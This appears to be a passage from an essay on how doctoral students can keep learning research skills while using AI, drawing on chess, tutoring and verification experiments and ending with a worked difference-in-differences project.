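The numbers in the last row are all the same. He found that this happens for any power *n*, and that the repeated number is always *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). This got him no closer to Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences and polynomials much better when he later learned about them at school.

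Subtraction is among the most routine work in mathematics, so anyone sorting his tasks in advance would have given it to a machine. A calculator would have produced the same rows, and he could still have discovered the pattern in them, but a chatbot would probably have told him the pattern straight away. Noticing the pattern was the valuable part. This suggests that people can separate routine work from formative work more often than Karamanis thinks, if they consider what the student gets to discover as well as the name of the task.

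Researchers will still sometimes misjudge which skills are worth learning. The economist Joshua Gans recalls in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that people who went to a library for one book often found a more useful one beside it. Few researchers would have called browsing the shelves a skill, and its benefit mostly disappeared when searching moved online.

A student who does a useless chore by hand loses some hours, but one who delegates a formative task may not realize for years that they failed to learn a skill. This is a good reason to do most tasks by hand the first few times, and it fits the physicists' view that students learn most from writing code at the beginning.

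### A test for sorting skills

One simple way to sort other skills is by whether research judgement depends on them. If a researcher without a skill would still catch important errors and choose equally good questions, the skill serves only to produce output, and a student can leave it to a tool once the tool does it well. The table applies this test to three tasks.

| Task | Helps detect errors? | Helps choose questions? | What a student should still learn |
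|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering plotting syntax | Rarely | No | How to read a plot and decide what to put in it |
| Deriving an estimator | Yes | Sometimes | Where the assumptions enter |
| Reading a proof | Less than before, if a computer has checked it | Yes | What each part of the argument is for |

**Plotting syntax** is the easiest case. A student who forgets the command for a logarithmic axis can ask for it and see at once whether it worked. They still need to know enough about logarithms to realize that such an axis can't show zeros, so data points may be missing from the plot. They also need to check the plot itself, because the agents in the particle physics project left some figures that were "fully nonsensical".

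**Deriving an estimator** is worth more. An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate of something unknown, and the most familiar is the average of *n* measurements. If each measurement has an uncertainty of *σ*, textbooks usually give the uncertainty of the average as *σ*/√*n*. To derive this, a student has to add up the uncertainty from each measurement and then deal with the terms for every *pair* of measurements. Those terms vanish only if the errors are unrelated. If every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the uncertainty is

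*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*)

Suppose 100 measurements each have a standard deviation of 10. If their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the average is 1. If a shared calibration problem gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty is about 7. A student who knows only the textbook formula, which assumes unrelated errors, could claim a discovery that isn't there. Deriving the formula shows the student which assumption to question.

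An agent in the particle physics project made a mistake of this type in the first draft of one analysis. It treated correlated uncertainties too simply and concluded that the data ruled out several standard simulations "at high significance". In another analysis, a faulty test made every fit look nearly perfect, with p-values of about 0.99. When a model is correct, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a run of values that high suggests an error.

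Other agents caught the first mistake, and the agent doing the second analysis replaced the faulty test on its own. This weakens the case for making students learn to catch such errors, although nobody can count the errors that both the agents and the physicists missed. Students should probably derive a few estimators by hand and let an agent do the algebra after that.

**Reading a proof** used to be the main way to check whether it was right. Even when Lean has verified a proof, a mathematician benefits from knowing why the argument works. Gowers's beginner could improve Nathanson's result only after seeing what each part of the old proof did. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues more generally that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. He says that the question people outside mathematics bring to a mathematician is probably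 not the one whose answer would help them most.

Reading mathematics may also become harder. Cohn finds that AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc" even when they are correct and contain new ideas. If he is right, mathematicians will need to become better readers, at least until models produce clearer explanations.

The answers in the table depend on what tools can do, which may change before a student who starts now graduates around 2031. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), an advocate of automating science, still thinks people are better at picking questions that are important and not merely solvable, and that they have a better tacit understanding of experiments. Baker expects AI to be as creative as the best human mathematicians "pretty soon". If models also become better than people at finding errors, then under the test students might eventually be able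 to hand over everything.

### Understanding as a purpose of research

Many researchers would still want students to learn in that case, because they consider human understanding one of the purposes of research. Hogg holds this view of astrophysics, and 25 Fields Medal winners applied it to mathematics in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Tao signed it and posted it on his blog, and more than 7,000 people had signed it within about a week.

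Baker explains why mathematicians used to have less need to distinguish between theorems, understanding and teaching. Proving an important theorem required thinking like a mathematician, and the people who could do that also trained students, so mathematicians could treat each of the three as a sign of the others. Now that a model can produce a theorem without the other two, they have to decide which they wanted, and Baker chooses understanding.

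Gowers did not sign the declaration, although he shares much of its concern. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. A student who mainly wants to see a problem solved has less reason to object when a model solves it.

Gans replies that people can still practise on solved problems, and notes that nobody mourned when Grigori Perelman solved another of the Millennium Prize problems in 2002. But mathematicians had years to absorb that one solution, and the declaration objects partly to how fast new ones now arrive, often without a proper explanation.

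Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes with the tools. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A community could understand an AI's proof in the same way, but it would still need many people who had each learned how to understand a part.

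If understanding is a purpose of research, students should keep deriving estimators and reading proofs even when a machine does both better. This argument doesn't apply to memorizing plotting syntax, which doesn't help anyone understand galaxies. The argument is also weaker in fields such as cancer research, where other people urgently need the results.

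## Which ways of using AI preserve learning?

Students can keep learning while using AI, but small differences in how it helps them can matter a lot. In a 12-week experiment, chess students who could press a button to see the best move improved less than half as much as students without the button. AI tutors that withhold answers have done well in some trials, but pupils in ordinary schools barely used one of them. Two experiments found no benefit from making people read or think before they consult AI. The rules proposed for doctoral training are mostly untested.

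### A button that revealed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, ran the chess experiment with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish school experiment. He describes it in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger.

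Everyone played practice games against a program set to their own level. At critical positions, the platform alerted them that there was a best move without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. A randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the platform, says the button was the only difference between the groups. Fan ranks experiments lower if they randomise only access to AI and let people choose how to use it, but this one randomised the kind of help.

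When tested without AI, students with the button had improved by 30%, and students without it by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that a gap remained weeks after the training ended.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer practice games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%, which would explain less than half of the gap between the groups. The rest presumably comes from what students did during the games. They pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The loss was concentrated in requests for help with positions that were hard but within the student's reach. Requests about very easy or far too difficult positions did little harm. But students chose when to ask, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

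The students knew that using the button could hold back their learning. One said that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on", and 40% of those with the button said they would prefer no tips at all in future training. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less learning, but stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones. Telling doctoral students to use AI responsibly is therefore probably not enough, even if they are capable and know the risk.

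Training with the button still seems to have been better than no training. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. But those members were not randomly assigned, and participants could earn bonuses of up to $150, so the comparison may overstate the platform's benefit.

### Playing against a computer

Chess players have trained with machines for decades, mostly to their benefit. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but most players in the Soviet Union had to wait until after 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to compare the two groups across hundreds of thousands of tournament games.

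They estimate that access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. This is a small gain, which raises a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. But the estimate covers everyone in a region, including people who never owned a chess computer, so users probably gained more. Western and Soviet players differed in many other ways, but their ratings diverged only in the years when one group had the machines and the other didn't. Players gained mainly if the best available computer was stronger than they were, and gained more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find.

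In the older kind of training, a chess computer replaced the opponent and the player still chose every move. Poulidis's students also played against a program, but they had an answer button that could replace their own choice. Yao points to another difference, that tournaments ban computers and so keep practice separate from testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the students with the button also expected to play people without using it.

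A model acting as a hostile referee is probably the closest thing to an opponent in research. The student writes an argument, the model raises objections, and the student has to work out which ones are right. The student therefore still generates ideas and corrects errors, which the model would do for them if it wrote the argument.

What students ask the model to review may also matter. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. AI feedback on failures improved later play and feedback on successes made it worse, but players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success. Because players chose what to review, other differences between them might explain part of these results. If the pattern carries over to research, students should ask the model to review their failed analyses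 at least as often as their successful ones.

Chess computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to them were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, probably because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired people make. A student who discusses research mainly with a model might similarly get too little practice at spotting people's mistakes.

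### Tutors that withhold the answer

The version of GPT-4 that gave Turkish students hints avoided the harm of the ordinary chatbot but did not improve their exam results. An AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course did better in a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), which *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises. Undergraduates took one lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with the tutor, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, measured by a test straight afterwards.

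This result is impressive because active classes are a demanding comparison. But the trial covered two lessons and tested students immediately, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. The trial is good evidence that a model can teach established physics, which doctoral students also need to learn. A supervisor couldn't easily build such a tutor around an open problem, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

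Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor under more ordinary conditions. For two school years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Students could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. It asked guiding questions but did not give answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, many of which also used practice software.

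Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or by 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. The tutor may have contributed little to this, since earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI imply similar gains per hour of practice. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

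Khanmigo's questions were supposed to make pupils think, but most of the pupils' messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils wrote no more often than before. One reason may be that beginners don't know enough to use such help. Chung, a researcher, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know."

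A tutor can avoid part of this problem by starting the conversation itself. In a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, an online platform opened a chat when a pupil's answer revealed a misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that pupils who received messages written by an AI model did at least as well as pupils with human tutors. Human tutors checked every AI message before sending it, and approved 76% with tiny edits or none.

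Help after a mistake doesn't always lead to lasting learning, though. FutureEd describes an AI tutor called Numi that walks pupils through the problem they just got wrong, whereas ordinary software shows a worked example they can skim. Oreopoulos and Low say that in their companion experiment, AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

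Supervised practice may matter more than the tutor. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a Khan Academy experiment in India in which staff protected practice time, supervised pupils and monitored their progress. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. A department that buys its students an AI tutor but doesn't set aside time for practice might see little benefit.

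Some newer assistants give learners more to do. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, describes a system in which learners act in a scenario, such as a legal case or a programming task, alongside AI agents with different roles. In two randomised studies, its users learned more legal reasoning than people using an ordinary chatbot, and mastered more new programming problems than people taught directly by the same model. The team that built the system also ran the studies, so an independent test would be more convincing.

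### Waiting, trying first and reflecting

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the chess experiment suggests that software should limit how often students can ask for help, or make them wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint. The experiment tested neither idea, and the evidence on similar ideas is discouraging.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test. One group had only the text, another could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best, but the group with the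 tutor throughout scored higher, though this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Students who had to wait to use the tutor sent a burst of long messages as soon as they could, while the others used it gradually as they read. Questions may be most useful while the student is still reading the relevant page. The tutor helped most for students who knew less to begin with and for those who said they rarely procrastinated.

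*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a test with a longer delay. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise checking health claims in one of three ways: seeing an AI model's answer first, examining the evidence first, or working from the sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. People who had examined the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and if anything did slightly worse (p = 0.052). The AI's answers during practice were always correct, so trusting them never led to a mistake.

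These results are evidence against making people wait as a general rule, but they don't rule out a benefit from attempting a hard problem first. Ten minutes with a clear textbook is not much of a struggle, and in the experiments on productive failure, attempting a problem before the lesson improved understanding. Having to produce an attempt probably helps a student more than having to wait for a set time.

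Students can also set up an assistant to ask for their own attempt at a question. In *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, Mol (2026) recommends first asking whether understanding the answer matters. If it does, he has his assistant question him and withhold the answer. For example, when he asks why an equation for merging particles contains a factor of ½, the model asks for his best guess. The factor is there because the sum counts every pair of particles twice. Someone who knows roughly what the sum means could work this out, but a student who doesn't may need a worked example first.

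Learning can also come after the AI has done the work. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates which ideas in an agent's code are new to the programmer, then queues short questions and lessons about them. This might suit professionals who have to work quickly, but nobody has yet tested whether they learn from it or just ignore the questions.

### Rules for doctoral training

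Departments have to decide what to require long before a trial of doctoral training could finish. The table lists five rules they might adopt.

| Rule | What it protects | Cost to the student | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try alone before using AI | Generating an answer and choosing a method | Hours or days, some of them wasted | Partly, by asking to see the attempt |
| Reproduce a known result by hand | Finding and correcting one's own errors | Weeks of work without a new paper | Partly, since finished code may be online |
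| Explain every step aloud | Recalling the work and noticing gaps | Preparation, and sometimes embarrassment | Yes, in a meeting |
| Take examinations without AI | Retrieval, and a reason to practise | Time to prepare | Yes, in a supervised room |
| Disclose AI use | Nothing directly | A few minutes, and perhaps some stigma | Hardly |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules with researchers.

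**Trying alone** also gives students something to compare with the model's answer, as experienced doctors seem to have. The student and supervisor should agree on a time limit in advance, perhaps an afternoon. If the method is completely new to the student, it makes more sense to study one worked example and then try a second problem alone.

**Reproducing a known result** lets students find out quickly whether they were right, which is rare in research. It resembles Tao's proposal to restrict AI tightly in training. The time it takes is a bigger obstacle, because a student who spends six weeks on an old result may fall behind one who uses an agent to write a new paper. A department could reduce this problem by requiring the exercise of all first-year students.

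**Explaining the work aloud** takes little effort to set up, and a supervisor can start next week. Research POP's *How can PhD training use AI without outsourcing independent thought?* (2026) similarly suggests asking what a student can explain after using a tool. Bob could get through a prepared talk with his agent's notes, so the supervisor has to ask follow-up questions and choose them carefully. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, for example, questions about what the code contained would have exposed the agent users, but questions about the effect of changing it would not have.

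**Requiring examinations without AI** is the easiest rule to enforce. Yao reports that a 2026 committee at MIT suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment prohibits it. Students would then have to decide for themselves how much practice they need, which is risky because the Turkish students asked for answers even though they had an exam coming. Frequent short tests would at least show students early if they are not learning. In research training, a test could include finding the mistakes in a short analysis, but an exam of a few hours cannot show whether a student is good at choosing a two-year project.

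Supervisors can use **disclosure** of AI use to decide which parts of a student's work to ask about, although disclosure doesn't make students practise. A statement at the end of a thesis comes too late to guide those questions, and few students write one. A running log of what the agent did would be more useful, provided that supervisors don't punish students for keeping it honestly.

### A first-year project, step by step

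Suppose a first-year student wants to know whether a ban on wood stoves reduced hospital admissions for asthma. She has ten years of records from 40 towns that introduced the ban in the same year and 60 that had no ban. She knows some statistics but has never used difference-in-differences. The division of work below is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
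| Predict the size of the effect and sketch the expected plot | Student alone | She can compare the result with her prediction |
| Clean the records for the first five towns | Student alone | She learns how the data go wrong |
| Clean the other 95 | Agent, following her written rules | The work is now repetitive, and she can check a sample |
| Calculate a simple estimate on paper | Student alone, after a worked example | She sees which assumption the method needs |
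| Write the main program | Student, with hints | She has to fix the conceptual errors herself |
| Decide whether the two groups of towns are comparable | Student, then criticism from a model | The conclusion depends on this judgement |
| Repeat the analysis with other dates and groups of towns | Agent | She already understands the method |
| Write the argument | Student, then criticism from a model | Drafting exposes gaps in her reasoning |
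| Format plots and references | Agent | This seldom helps her find errors |

Doing the calculation on paper takes a few minutes. Suppose yearly admissions fell from 50 to 40 per 10,000 people in towns with the ban, and from 48 to 44 in the others. The first group fell by 10 and the second by 4, so the ban's estimated effect is a reduction of 6. Subtracting the 4 makes sense only if admissions would have fallen equally in both groups without the ban. Doing the subtraction herself gives her a reason to check whether admissions in the two groups were moving in parallel before the ban.

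The student can learn from cleaning the first few towns' data herself, even though the job seems well suited to the agent. She might find that a hospital closed in a town with the ban and that its patients then went to a town without one. Recorded admissions would fall in the first town and rise in the second, making the ban look more effective than it was. An agent might detect this too, but a student who has seen such a case is more likely to check whether it did.

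While she writes the main program, the assistant can point out a missing bracket immediately, because hunting for it would teach her little about asthma or statistics. If her estimate has the wrong sign, the assistant should ask her which group she subtracted from which. She can then test the finished program on a copy of the data in which she has lowered every admission rate in the ban towns by 5 after the ban. The estimated reduction should rise from 6 to 11. She can run the same test on any version that the agent writes later.

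She will be tempted to ask for the whole program, probably the night before a meeting. Her supervisor could help by giving the agent read-only access to the main analysis file. She could get around this by opening another chatbot, but some people would welcome the barrier, judging by the chess students who wanted no tips.

In her second project, the agent can take over more of the steps she did alone in the first, as long as she can still explain each one and find an error her supervisor has planted in it. If she can't, she should do that step by hand again.
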